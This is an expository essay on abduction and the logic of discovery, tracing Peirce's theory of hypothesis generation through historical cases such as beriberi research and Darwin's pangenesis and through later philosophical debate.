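# Abduction and the logic of discovery: where hypotheses come from

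## What it means to ask where hypotheses come from

Hypothesis generation is the step of an inquiry at which someone first proposes a candidate explanation. Philosophers have long discussed it, usually calling it discovery, and psychologists and computer scientists took it up in the twentieth century. It limits what testing can achieve, because an experiment can only decide among explanations that someone has already thought of. Research on beriberi around 1900 is an example.

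Beriberi damages the nerves, and in the late nineteenth century it killed many people in Asia. *The Lessons of Beri-Beri* (1901), an account of a talk by the physician Patrick Manson, repeats his figure that over 75 per cent of labourers on some plantations died within a year. Of the two theories current at the time, one blamed a microbe and the other blamed a monotonous rice diet that provided too little nitrogen, which in practice meant protein.

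Christiaan Eijkman, a physician in the Dutch colony of Java, was looking for the microbe behind beriberi when he found that chickens fed on polished rice developed a nerve disease much like it. Adding back the silverskin, the thin layer that polishing removes, prevented the disease. *Eijkman's Contribution to the Discovery of Vitamins* records that he also showed that the protein and salts in the silverskin did not account for the effect. According to Utrecht University's *Christiaan Eijkman*, he supposed that the bran protected against a poison made by a bacterium.

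His successor Gerrit Grijns went on to rule out a lack of minerals or fats, and then a toxic effect of rice starch, by producing the same disease in chickens that ate meat heated under pressurised steam, according to World Neurology's *Gerrit Grijns in Java*. Physiologists of the time thought a complete diet consisted of protein, carbohydrate, fat, mineral salts and water. The cause lay in none of these, so testing them further would not have found it. In 1901 Grijns proposed that the food lacked some other natural substance that nerves and muscles need in small amounts, now called vitamin B1.

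People at the time could already imagine a disease caused by a lack of something. Carter (1977), in *The Germ Theory, Beriberi, and the Deficiency Theory of Disease*, shows that British physicians regarded scurvy as a dietary deficiency for most of the nineteenth century. In 1840 one of them, George Budd, speculated that chemists would eventually identify the essential element common to the plants that cure it. Yet for years nobody in Java considered the lack of an unidentified nutrient as a possible cause of beriberi.

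### Generation, pursuit and acceptance

A hypothesis is a claim that would account for certain facts if it were true, and whose truth is still unsettled. People do at least three things with a hypothesis, and much confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish them. Generation is first proposing it. Pursuit is spending effort on developing or testing it, without yet believing it. Acceptance is taking it to be true, or close enough to the truth to rely on. Grijns generated the deficiency hypothesis in 1901 and pursued it by trying, without success, to extract the protective substance from rice bran. According to Utrecht University, Eijkman accepted only in 1916 that a food deficiency could cause beriberi.

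Deduction and induction, the two forms of reasoning that textbooks usually teach, do little to explain the first of these steps. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all chickens that live on polished rice fall ill, and these chickens live on polished rice, then these chickens will fall ill. Induction extends a pattern beyond the observed cases. If every flock so far has fallen ill on polished rice, the next one probably will too. Neither inference introduces an idea that was not already in its premises, so the idea of an unknown substance in the bran has to come from somewhere else. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it abduction.

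### The best of a bad lot

Where hypotheses come from matters because testing cannot be relied on to make up for poor ones. Testing usually ends in a comparison among the hypotheses people have thought of, and one of them will come out best even if all of them are wrong.

The usual way to draw a conclusion from such a comparison is to accept the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its available rivals, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that this rule lets us choose only among the hypotheses that people happen to have proposed, "so our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Weighing the evidence can show that one hypothesis beats its rivals. To believe it, he argued, we also need a reason to think that the truth is more likely than not to be among the hypotheses compared, and the comparison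 does not supply one.

The best hypothesis on a list can be true only if the list contains a true one, so its probability cannot exceed the probability that the list contains the truth. If that probability is 0.4 given all the evidence, the best hypothesis has a probability of at most 0.4, however far ahead of the others it is. In Java, every known nutrient failed its test, which at least gave Grijns a sign that something was missing from the list. The danger is greater when a listed hypothesis does fairly well, as Eijkman's bacterial poison did for him.

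Van Fraassen anticipated several objections. Opponents might claim that humans have a natural gift for hitting on the right range of hypotheses. He replies that natural selection favours traits that have already proved useful, whereas a new theory's success lies in the future. Opponents might also argue that scientists have to work on some theory and so may as well believe the best one they have. He answers with an example from William James. A walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open, and either choice will very probably kill her. It is reasonable for her to jump even at poor odds, and her jumping does not show that she expected to land safely. Similarly, a scientist may reasonably stake her career on a theory without expecting it to be true, provided she would count the career worthwhile if it ended up exposing the theory's limits. Van Fraassen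 is distinguishing pursuing a theory from accepting it, though he does not use those words.

A more cautious opponent would say only that explanatory power is a fallible sign of truth. Van Fraassen answers with a bolder argument. There are probably many theories, most never formulated, that fit all the present evidence and explain it as well as our best one does. They contradict one another, so most are false. We know nothing that sets our theory apart from the rest, so we should think it probably false too. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong took van Fraassen to be having a bit of fun. Van Fraassen admits that he thinks he knows what is wrong with the argument, but insists that believers in the rule cannot answer it on their own terms. This argument is the weakest part of his case, but his simpler point about the list does not depend on it.

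Van Fraassen still agrees that picking the best of several alternatives is common sense if someone already has reason to think the truth is among them. Finnur Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* divides the replies into those that concede the problem and reformulate the rule, and those that find a fault in the objection. Kevin Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024) takes the first approach. In Davey's version, nobody may apply the rule without certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which delays its use until fairly late in an inquiry. That seems a sensible repair, but anyone who uses the rule now has to explain why the search for candidates was good enough.

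### Theories that nobody had thought of

Van Fraassen's argument shows that a list of hypotheses may be bad, but how often this happens is a historical question. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that besides two hypotheses that fit the known phenomena, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to support this claim with historical evidence. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, summarises the case. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to the present one. At each stage, the existing evidence also supported the next theory, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford argues that this has happened in virtually every field, and infers that our own best theories probably have equally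 good rivals that nobody has proposed, which he calls unconceived alternatives.

Stanford's detailed cases come from the study of heredity, and *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) covers the best known of them. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by division and collect in the reproductive organs, and the offspring grows from them. The hypothesis would explain why children resemble their parents, whose gemmules they receive. It would also explain how a lost limb regrows, because gemmules gather at the wound, and why a grandparent's trait can reappear, because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. In Darwin's scheme the parent's body causes the child's features. He did not see that both might instead be effects of a common cause, a hereditary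 material that produces the parent's body and also passes to the child, which is roughly the modern view.

Darwin received this alternative in a letter from his cousin Francis Galton. In *From Francis Galton 3 November 1875*, Galton explained that he took the sexual elements to be as old as any part of the body, and the parent's bodily structure to be only a sample of what mattered in heredity. Darwin replied on 7 November that he found the essay excessively difficult and could not fully grasp it (Karl Pearson prints the reply in *Life of Francis Galton*).

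The letter helps Stanford, since it shows that Darwin struggled to understand the rival theory even when someone presented it to him. It also helps Stanford's critics, because although Darwin did not think of the common-cause theory, someone else did within seven years. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, develops this objection, which began with Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith. They argue that even if individual scientists are bad at conceiving of rivals, science as a whole may not be, given enough people and time. Stanford answers that the space of serious alternatives appears to have no clear bounds, so no finite search could exhaust it. Ruhmkorff replies that Stanford's historical cases cannot establish this, just as people who often fail to notice tigers have not shown that there are always tigers nearby. Stanford also drew his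 cases from theories that scientists later discarded, and it is no surprise that a discarded theory usually gave way to something new.

How far a fruitless search should reassure us is a question with a partial mathematical answer. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, considers a class of theories for which nobody has found an equally well-supported rival. Let p be the share of theories in the wider class that have no such rival at all. Let s be the chance that scientists would have found a rival where one exists. Then the probability that a theory without a known rival really has none is

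1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

If one theory in five is free of rivals (p = 0.2) and scientists find nine out of ten of the rivals there are (s = 0.9), the formula gives about 0.71. If they find only three in ten, it gives about 0.26. Nobody has measured s for any real science, and Dellsén makes only comparative claims about it. It should be higher where many trained people have worked on a subject for a long time and were willing to consider other approaches, and lower where the subject is remote from ordinary ways of thinking. Dellsén therefore argues that we cannot simply project the failures of small nineteenth-century communities onto long-established modern theories. In effect, s measures how good a community is at generating hypotheses, and our confidence in a theory with no known rivals should depend heavily on it.

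Scientists can also protect themselves from false hypotheses by being slow to believe them. Novick and Scholl point out in *Presume It Not* that most biologists never accepted Darwin's hypothesis. George Henry Lewes, a sympathetic critic, granted in 1868 that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt and might lead to great discoveries, but he complained that all its elements were inferences. The only evidence for gemmules was the facts they would explain. Novick and Scholl call such a hypothesis "pursuit-worthy but not belief-worthy". Withholding belief kept Lewes from accepting a false hypothesis, but it did not bring the right theory any closer.

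The same question arises for AI systems. Developers train these systems instead of programming goals into them, so a researcher who wants to know a system's goal has to propose a goal hypothesis, a claim about what outcome its behaviour aims at, and then test it. If nobody has thought of the actual goal, a wrong hypothesis may pass the tests. The field is young, so researchers have had little time to look for alternatives.

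### A method, or a happy thought

If so much depends on the list, is there a procedure for making a good one? The English polymath William Whewell gave this question its lasting form in 1840 by dividing discovery into three parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains. Discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". The investigator then binds a set of facts together under one general conception, which Whewell called colligation. This involves going back and forth between sharpening the facts by observation and measurement and clarifying the idea by spelling out its definitions and assumptions. The last part is verification, in which the result must explain the existing data and predict new observations. It gains further support if it also explains facts of a different kind, which Whewell called consilience.

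Whewell thought that rules could guide colligation and verification, but not the happy thought. He believed that only geniuses had such thoughts, though he did not regard them as luck. He compared the fact that sets off a discovery to a spark that fires a gun "already loaded and pointed". Grijns fits this description fairly well. The long series of failed explanations had prepared him, and the notion of partial starvation then connected the sick chickens, the polished rice and the protective bran.

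*Discovery, logic of* (Nickles, 1998) describes a more ambitious view held before Whewell, when Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths. Bacon's investigator was to draw up tables of the cases where a property is present and where it is absent, evaluate them, refine the result by further trials, and so arrive at the underlying nature responsible for the property. On this view, generating a claim correctly also proves it, much as a correct calculation proves its result. Historians now think the three men were less dogmatic than later philosophers suggested, and that they expected only moral certainty, the degree of assurance on which a sensible person acts. Still, the view that a method produces hypotheses is one extreme answer to the question of where they come from.

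At the other extreme, many philosophers of the early twentieth century held that a new hypothesis is a leap that no rule can guide. They kept the unanalysable "happy thought" from Whewell's account of discovery and dropped most of the rest. They left the study of discovery to psychologists because they distinguished the context of discovery (how someone came to think of an idea) from the context of justification (the reasons that show it to be correct).

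Much of the later dispute depends on which of two senses of "logic of discovery" is meant. In the narrow sense, it means rules that derive new hypotheses mechanically, so that anyone who applied them to the same facts would get the same result. In the broad sense, it covers any reasoned pattern by which people reach hypotheses. Pragmatist philosophers such as John Dewey and F. C. S. Schiller used "logic" in the broad sense, for operations like classifying, deciding what is relevant and drawing analogies. These operations are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often shorten a search but guarantee nothing. One can deny that there is a logic of discovery in the narrow sense and still think that some ways of searching are better than others. Grijns's reasoning fits the broad sense. By elimination, he concluded that the diet lacked something outside the known list, but he still had to choose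 between the hypothesis that the nerves themselves need the missing substance and the hypothesis that it helps the body resist a microbe that attacks them.

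## Peirce's abduction: creating a hypothesis or choosing one

Peirce thought that the step to a new hypothesis was a distinct form of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction. If he was right, logicians can study it, and it is less mysterious than Whewell's happy thought. His meaning is hard to determine because he changed his mind during more than fifty years of work on the subject and used the names hypothesis, retroduction and presumption as well as abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports a common complaint that his writings on abduction give no coherent picture of it. His readers mainly dispute whether abduction creates hypotheses or only chooses among them.

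### From white beans to surprising facts

In 1878 Peirce rearranged the three lines of a simple argument about beans. One line states a rule, another a case that falls under the rule, and the third the result. Any two can serve as premises for the other.

| Form of reasoning | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: these beans came from this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
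| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Hypothesis | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came from this bag. |

Peirce imagined walking into a room that contains several bags of beans, with a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds that one bag holds only white beans, and he guesses that the handful came from it. In an example from his travels, he landed at a port in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four other horsemen holding a canopy over the man's head. He could think of nobody except the governor who would be honoured this way, so he inferred that the man was the governor.

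These conclusions go beyond their premises, since another bag might also hold white beans. But the reasoner already knows the bag and the rule, and only applies the rule backwards. The form doesn't help when nobody knows the relevant rule. Grijns, for example, could not have argued back from a rule about vitamin B1, because no one had formulated one.

Peirce himself came to think the scheme misleading. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, cites a passage of 1902 in which Peirce admits a "capital error". He had confused abduction with a type of induction, partly because he took the forms of the syllogism, the two-premise argument of traditional logic, to be more fundamental than they are. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he told his audience that he had given up introducing the subject that way. He set out a new form in another lecture of 1903, in the passage printed as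 *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose someone finds a puddle on the kitchen floor one morning. If the dishwasher hose had leaked overnight, a puddle would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect the hose.

The reasoning now begins with a surprise. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce explains that an event we expected teaches us nothing new, while one we did not expect makes us want a new idea to connect it with what we already know. A can be a particular event or a general theory, so the reasoner no longer has to start from an established rule. The conclusion is also more guarded, although Peirce had already called hypothesis a weak kind of argument in 1878.

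Peirce also changed his view of abduction's place in inquiry, as Yu and Zenker (2017) explain in *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn’t IBE* (IBE stands for inference to the best explanation). At first he treated abduction, deduction and induction as ways of supporting a conclusion with evidence. Later he gave each a separate job. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what we should observe if the hypothesis is true, and induction checks whether we do observe it. Most of the support for the hypothesis therefore comes after abduction.

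### Frankfurt's objection

Peirce wrote that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the 1903 schema cannot do this, because the hypothesis, A, already appears in its second line. Anyone who says that a leaking hose would make the puddle a matter of course has already thought of the leaking hose. The inference gives them reason to suspect that the hose is leaking, but the idea must have come from somewhere else.

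Peirce had noticed the difficulty, and directly after the schema he remarks that nobody can conjecture A by abduction until its entire content is present in the premise. He then argues that reasoning, unlike perception, is under our control, and that self-control only inhibits and "originates nothing". The material of a new idea must ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind". In *The Three Cotary Propositions*, from the same set of lectures, he describes the suggestion as coming "like a flash", though its elements were in the mind before. On this account the novelty lies in the combination, as when the person in the kitchen, who already knew about hoses and puddles, connects the two.

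Douglas Anderson replied to Frankfurt in 1986 that the A in the premise and the A in the conclusion are the same idea and occur to the reasoner together. The conclusion depends logically on the premise, but the premise need not come first in time. Mohammadian grants that this answers Frankfurt's claim that someone must have invented A before drawing the conclusion. But it leaves open the possibility that A came first, from a source other than abduction, and Peirce held that new ideas have no other source.

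Michael Hoffmann's 1999 version of the objection is that the schema relates A to C once the reasoner has both, but does not explain how anyone gets from C to A. This version does not depend on timing. The three lines would be the same whether the person in the kitchen thought of the hose suddenly, heard the idea from a neighbour, or reached it by going through a list of appliances. The objection seems decisive against the schema as an account of how hypotheses are generated, but Peirce's interpreters disagree about whether he had a better account elsewhere.

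### Three readings and a fourth

In 2008, Daniel McKaughan distinguished three interpretations of Peirce's abduction. On the generative reading, abduction is the reasoning by which people come up with explanatory hypotheses. On the justificatory reading, it shows that a hypothesis is probably true. On the pursuitworthiness reading, people use it to decide which available hypothesis is worth testing.

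The justificatory reading has the least support. In its favor, the schema ends with a reason to suspect "that A is true", and Peirce's early papers treat hypothesis as a way of supporting a claim. But in 1903 he wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely puts a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". In 1901 he had called likelihoods "treacherous guides" and complained that nothing had wasted so much research effort as inquirers' attachment to them. In his view, even facts that make a hypothesis objectively probable only recommend it for testing. McKaughan and Mohammadian both reject the justificatory reading of the mature Peirce.

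The generative reading rests on Peirce's plainest statements. In 1903 he defined abduction as "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis", and *Lowell Lecture VII* defines it as the reasoning by which we come to set one up. But he also held that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, and he credited new hypotheses to a guessing instinct, whose suggestions an inquirer cannot fully justify. If hypotheses come from instinct, it is hard to see how forming them can be an inference.

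In his entry in the Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, Tomis Kapitan concluded that creating a hypothesis is not an inference. He treated choosing a hypothesis for further scrutiny as a practical inference, about what to do, that is deductively valid when correct.

Shaffer (2022), in *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, retraces how Kapitan came to see Peirce's theory of abduction as a muddle. Kapitan found that Peirce was committed to four claims: that abduction is or includes inference, that its purpose is both to generate hypotheses and to select them, that it covers every operation that produces theories, and that it cannot be reduced to deduction or induction. He tried to repair the schema so that all four would hold by adding a premise that A is more economical than the rivals the reasoner has in mind. When he concluded from this that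 A is more plausible than those rivals, he judged the argument a valid deduction, and so not a third kind of reasoning. When he concluded instead that anyone who wants an explanation of C should examine A further, the argument made good sense, but as practical advice, and neither version of the argument produces A.

Yu and Zenker defend the generative reading. They point out that Peirce compares no rival hypotheses in the case of the Turkish governor, or when he supposes from fossil fish found far inland that the sea once covered the land. They keep the 1903 schema and add five questions for checking such arguments: whether the situation calls for abduction, whether the observation is reliable, whether it is complete, whether C follows from A, and whether A is testable and plausible. These questions would help a reasoner reject bad conjectures, but they do not answer Hoffmann's objection,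 since none of them concerns where A came from.

McKaughan favours the pursuitworthiness reading. One of the best passages for it is right beside the schema, where Peirce speaks of "adopting an explanatory hypothesis" and adds that this is just what abduction is. Peirce also drew up rules for ranking hypotheses by what it would cost to test them. Following rules is deliberate, so on this reading abduction clearly counts as reasoning.

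Frankfurt considered and rejected a reading of this kind. He argued that infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact, so a schema that requires only that A account for C rules out almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would make the fact a matter of course in the sense of explaining it satisfactorily. But even a good explanation may not be worth pursuing. Mohammadian gives the example of the hypothesis that someone will pay the author a million dollars for writing the paper, which would explain the writing very well but isn't worth investigating.

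Other texts count against the pursuitworthiness reading. Peirce thought that only a genius like Galileo or Maxwell could make the abductions that reveal laws of nature, and that even Albert Michelson, who won the Nobel Prize in physics a few years later, lacked this talent. Ranking a list of hypotheses by rules would not require genius. Peirce also describes both creating and choosing hypotheses in a single passage, where abduction "originates every proposition" and good logic enables inquirers to reach the true hypothesis at small expense.

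Mohammadian therefore proposes a unified reading in which abduction has two phases. Instinct generates a few plausible hypotheses, and then the reasoner ranks them by rule to decide what to test. Mohammadian answers the objection that an instinctive phase cannot belong to an inference by arguing that, for Peirce, every inference has an involuntary part. In a deduction we deliberately bring the premises together and accept the conclusion, but in between we cannot help seeing that it follows. In 1898 Peirce described abduction in similar terms, as a "surrender to the Insistence of an Idea". Mohammadian would also drop the schema. Peirce used it only once after 1890, and in a letter of 1910 he blamed logicians for thinking of inference too formally.

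This is the most convincing of the four interpretations of Peirce, because it does not have to explain away half of what he wrote. The comparison with deduction is less secure. In a deduction we cannot help seeing that one thing follows from another, which anyone can check, whereas in an abduction we cannot help having an idea, and at that moment there is nothing to check. Peirce saw this weakness. He wrote in 1908 that anyone who pleads that we cannot help yielding to a suggestion is merely confessing a failure to control our thoughts, although he took the strength of the impulse as a sign that it was instinctive.

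The abduction in the puddle example is different on each reading. The person in the kitchen thinks of a leaking hose, a blocked drain at the back of the fridge, and the dog's bowl. The hose seems the most likely cause, but checking it means dragging out the dishwasher, while checking the bowl takes only a glance, so the person checks the bowl first. On the generative reading, the abduction is thinking of the three possible causes. On the pursuitworthiness reading, it is deciding the order in which to check them. On the unified reading, it includes both steps. On the justificatory reading, it is the conclusion that the hose probably leaked.

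Suppose the rain had blown in under the back door, but this never crossed the person's mind. On the pursuitworthiness reading, the abduction was faultless because it put the available candidates in a sensible order, but on the generative and unified readings it failed because it did not supply the correct hypothesis. A definition under which this is a failure is more useful to anyone worried about unconceived alternatives.

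### How abduction became inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, which none of Peirce's later texts describes. Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965 and remarked that it corresponded approximately to what others had called abduction. Yu and Zenker note that the word "abduction" occurs nowhere else in his paper. Later writers equated the two anyway. Ian Hacking credited Peirce with inference to the best explanation in 1983, and in 1994 the artificial intelligence researchers John and Susan Josephson defined abduction as that inference.

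McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, traced this confusion through the work of Harman, van Fraassen, Paul Thagard and Peter Lipton, and found that all of them either failed to cite Peirce or cited him incorrectly. Thagard was right that Peirce's early work anticipates the modern idea in one sense, but McAuliffe concludes that the two terms were never proper synonyms. Jiang (2024), in *The relation of Peirce's abduction to inference to the best explanation*, still presents inference to the best explanation as what Peirce originally proposed, although Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

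Careless citation is probably only part of the reason. In a separate paper, *Abduction*, Mohammadian points to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 criticised Peirce's abduction for mixing the psychology of discovery with the logic of evidence. Philosophers who followed Reichenbach in setting discovery aside were left to study how to evaluate explanations already proposed.

Lipton's favourite example of inference to the best explanation is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in nineteenth-century Vienna who wanted to know why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity ward than in another. Diet was the same in both wards, so it could not explain the difference. The women's position during delivery did differ, but when Semmelweis changed it, the death rate stayed the same. Medical students who had been dissecting corpses attended women only in the ward with more deaths. When he made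 the students disinfect their hands, that ward's death rate fell to the level of the other's.

Lipton describes this as a series of filters, each of which removes candidates. Asking what differs between the wards shows an investigator where to look, so his account helps explain how hypotheses are generated. But a filter cannot add candidates. Mohammadian concludes that Lipton explains why lists of hypotheses are short but says little about how hypotheses get onto them.

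Using the same word for both operations makes it easy to overlook that abduction adds candidates while inference to the best explanation tries to end up with one. Yu and Zenker suggest that people who want certainty may therefore come to see further hypotheses as adding uncertainty, even though a sound choice requires an exhaustive list. The conclusion also becomes stronger without any new evidence, going from a reason to suspect A in Peirce's schema to the claim that the hypothesis is probably true in the Josephsons' version. Abduction in Peirce's sense is the step that could add the truth to van Fraassen's bad lot, and philosophers who use the word for comparing hypotheses are left without a name for that step.

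### Selecting, creating and searching

The Italian philosopher Lorenzo Magnani uses the single word "abduction" but distinguishes two kinds. In selective abduction, the reasoner picks an explanation from an existing stock, as a plumber does with the usual causes of a leak. In creative abduction, the reasoner produces an explanation that was not in the stock, as Grijns did. Selecting in this sense differs from ranking hypotheses for testing. A plumber who recalls that fridge drains often block is proposing that explanation for this puddle for the first time, and so is still generating a hypothesis, even though the idea is old. Much everyday hypothesis generation is probably selective.

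Magnani also denies that generating a hypothesis and evaluating it are separate processes. He argues that because endlessly many hypotheses would fit any set of facts, people conjecture only those with some chance of passing a test, and so evaluate as they conjecture. Yu and Zenker reply with a deliberately silly case in which someone sees two estranged friends jogging together and explains this by saying that a flower smells nice. We reject the explanation at once, but someone had to conjecture it first, and a person can conjecture something without judging it. Their reply establishes that the two steps are distinct, but it does not settle whether the ideas that occur to us have already been selected unconsciously, as Peirce's view of instinct implies.

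Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, gave up the idea that abduction is an inference and regarded it as a strategy for finding answers to why-questions. Shaffer accepts that the search as a whole is not an inference but finds three inferences within it. One is that a hypothesis is possible given what we know, another is that there are practical reasons to develop it, and the last, an inference to the best explanation, is that it is likely to be true.

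Gerhard Schurz took the idea of search further in 2008 by sorting abductions into patterns. For him, a pattern's crucial function is to serve as a search strategy for a given kind of situation, leading "in a reasonable time to a most promising explanatory conjecture", which investigators then test. This changes how we judge abduction, since a strategy is good if it tends to reach promising conjectures quickly, whether or not they follow from anything. Schurz's account also avoids Frankfurt's objection, because instructions for finding a hypothesis A do not have to contain A.

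The form Peirce proposed in 1878 and later abandoned works adequately as a strategy of this kind. A person goes through the rules they know, picks out those whose result matches what they have observed, and proposes the corresponding cases. Someone who knows that leaking hoses, blocked fridge drains and upset bowls all leave water on the floor will reach all three hypotheses this way, but will think of the rain only if they also know that water can blow in under a door. The 1903 form has no such limit on A, but it includes no instruction for finding A.

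## Peirce's guessing instinct, and whether it works on artificial minds

Peirce thought people find hypotheses through a guessing instinct, and he inferred this from how few wrong guesses scientists seem to make.

### A dozen guesses out of trillions

In a 1903 lecture, which Mohammadian quotes, Peirce imagined a physicist who finds a new phenomenon in the laboratory. The positions of the planets might have caused it, or the dowager empress of China might have spoken a magic word a year earlier. Trillions of trillions of such hypotheses are possible and only one is true, yet Peirce said the physicist comes very near the true one after "two or three or at the very most a dozen guesses". In *Guessing*, an essay of about 1907, he gave a more cautious estimate. A being with no sense of what was plausible could connect any event with a million others, and those connections could combine, giving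 at least a million million candidate explanations.

Random guessing would almost never find the right hypothesis among so many candidates. Nubiola (2005), in *Abduction or the logic of surprise*, quotes a 1901 manuscript in which Peirce imagines a man stabbed in a New York street and a chief of police who guesses the murderer's name by putting a finger on one in the directory. Peirce thought Newton had faced worse odds, because more laws of attraction would have fitted Kepler's laws of planetary motion than there are names in the directory. Newton assumed that the true law was simple, but Peirce regarded that assumption as just another guess.

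The argument has four steps:

1. Any fact has an enormous number of possible explanations, of which one is true.
2. Scientists usually get close to the true one within about a dozen guesses.
3. Chance would almost never produce this result.
4. So the human mind must have some disposition to guess well.

Peirce thought our instinctive guesses are wrong more often than right, but right far more often than they would be by chance.

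Twenty years earlier he had rejected the idea. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, quotes an 1883 paper in which Peirce discusses people who suppose that the mind is specially adapted to the universe. He objected that if hypothesis needed such an adaptation to be valid, it would not be a valid form of reasoning in its own right, because the reasoner would be deducing a probable conclusion from an unstated premise about how well minds fit the world. This objection matters less for his later theory, in which abduction only proposes hypotheses and any support comes from later testing. An instinct could then explain why the proposals are worth testing without serving as a premise.

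### Where the instinct would come from

Paavola follows Shanahan in dividing Peirce's grounds for believing in the instinct into theistic, metaphysical and naturalistic ones. The theistic ground, that abduction gives us hints from God, will persuade only people who share Peirce's religion. The metaphysical ground is that the mind developed under the same laws as the rest of nature and so tends to think in nature's pattern. But developing under those laws isn't enough to produce such a tendency, since rivers also developed under them and have no tendency to guess them.

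Peirce's naturalistic argument for a guessing instinct compares humans with animals, and Paavola finds three separate ideas in the comparison. One is inherited adaptation. A newly hatched chick thinks of picking something up and eating it without first going through every possible theory, and Peirce asked why humans alone should lack such a gift. He held that the instincts for getting food must include some tendency to think truly about physics, and the instincts for reproduction some tendency to think truly about "psychics", meaning other minds.

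Another idea is that guessing resembles perception. The same drawing can look like one thing and then another, so even seeing involves interpretation. The last idea is that people pick up small clues without noticing them and base on these clues the guesses that seem to come from nowhere.

Only Peirce's idea that we use clues without noticing them begins to explain how a good guess comes about. Paavola has some reason to complain that "instinct" can be just a name for a process nobody understands. Peirce's evidence for unnoticed clues was a story and an experiment.

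### The stolen watch

Peirce tells the story in *Guessing* and swears it is exact. In 1879 he took a steamer to New York, felt unwell in the morning, and hurried ashore, leaving behind his overcoat and a $350 watch that belonged to his employer, the United States Coast Survey. When he returned, they were gone. He had the Black waiters, about twenty men, stand in a row and chatted with each of them, looking for some sign of guilt, but noticed none. He told himself he had to name somebody, with or without a reason. He walked a small loop, and by the time he turned back to the men he was certain which of them was the thief.

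The man refused Peirce's offer of fifty dollars to return the stolen things. Peirce went to the Pinkerton detective agency, where he admitted that he had no reason for his suspicion. Its detective learned that the suspect was the captain's valet and concluded that he could not have been on the deck where Peirce had slept, so he followed a known crook among the waiters instead, and found nothing. Peirce then offered pawnbrokers a reward of $150, and the pawnbroker who had the watch described Peirce's suspect. Peirce went to the man's flat and found his watch chain at the bottom of a trunk. Peirce's coat was in a bundle on a piano in the flat across the landing.

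Peirce believed that the conversations had given him signs too faint to notice, and that straining to detect them had got in the way. He thought the signs could guide him once he gave up and decided to choose at random.

This is weak evidence. A random choice among twenty men is right one time in twenty, and most people make many such guesses in a lifetime. Peirce says he could tell many other true tales of successful guesses, but he mentions no failed ones. He had also assumed from the start that the thief was one of these men, so instinct at most helped him choose from a list he already had.

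### Differences nobody could feel

The experiment is better evidence. Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow carried it out at Johns Hopkins University and reported it in 1884. *Science and Philosophy*, a volume of Peirce's collected papers, reprints their report. Followers of the German scientist Gustav Fechner held that people can't tell two sensations apart unless they differ by some minimum amount. If so, judgments about smaller differences should be wrong as often as right.

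Peirce and Jastrow took turns as subject. The subject sat behind a screen with a fingertip against the arm of an adapted post-office scale, while the other man changed the weight on it. The pressure either rose slightly and fell back, or fell slightly and rose again. They used a shuffled pack of red and black cards to choose between the two, so the subject could not use the operator's habits to guess. The subject said which change he had felt and rated his confidence from 0, when it seemed nonsensical to answer at all, to 3. Each man did 150 trials in a two-hour sitting.

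Accuracy declined gradually as the differences shrank. When the pressures differed by 10 per cent, Peirce made 2 errors in 50 trials. At 3 per cent he averaged about 19 errors, and at 1.5 per cent about 22, where guessing would give 25. His average confidence at these small differences was 0.2 or 0.3. The errors closely followed the curve that probability theory predicts, with no sign of a threshold. Even among answers that the subject rated 0, about three in five were correct.

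Peirce later recalled that nearly a thousand answers were rated 0. If that is right, chance alone would produce so many correct ones less than once in a billion repetitions. Peirce and Jastrow were the only subjects, and a rating of 0 meant only that a man noticed no preference when he paid as much attention as he conveniently could. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can use information they do not know they have. They inferred that we learn what is going on in one another's minds largely from sensations too faint to notice.

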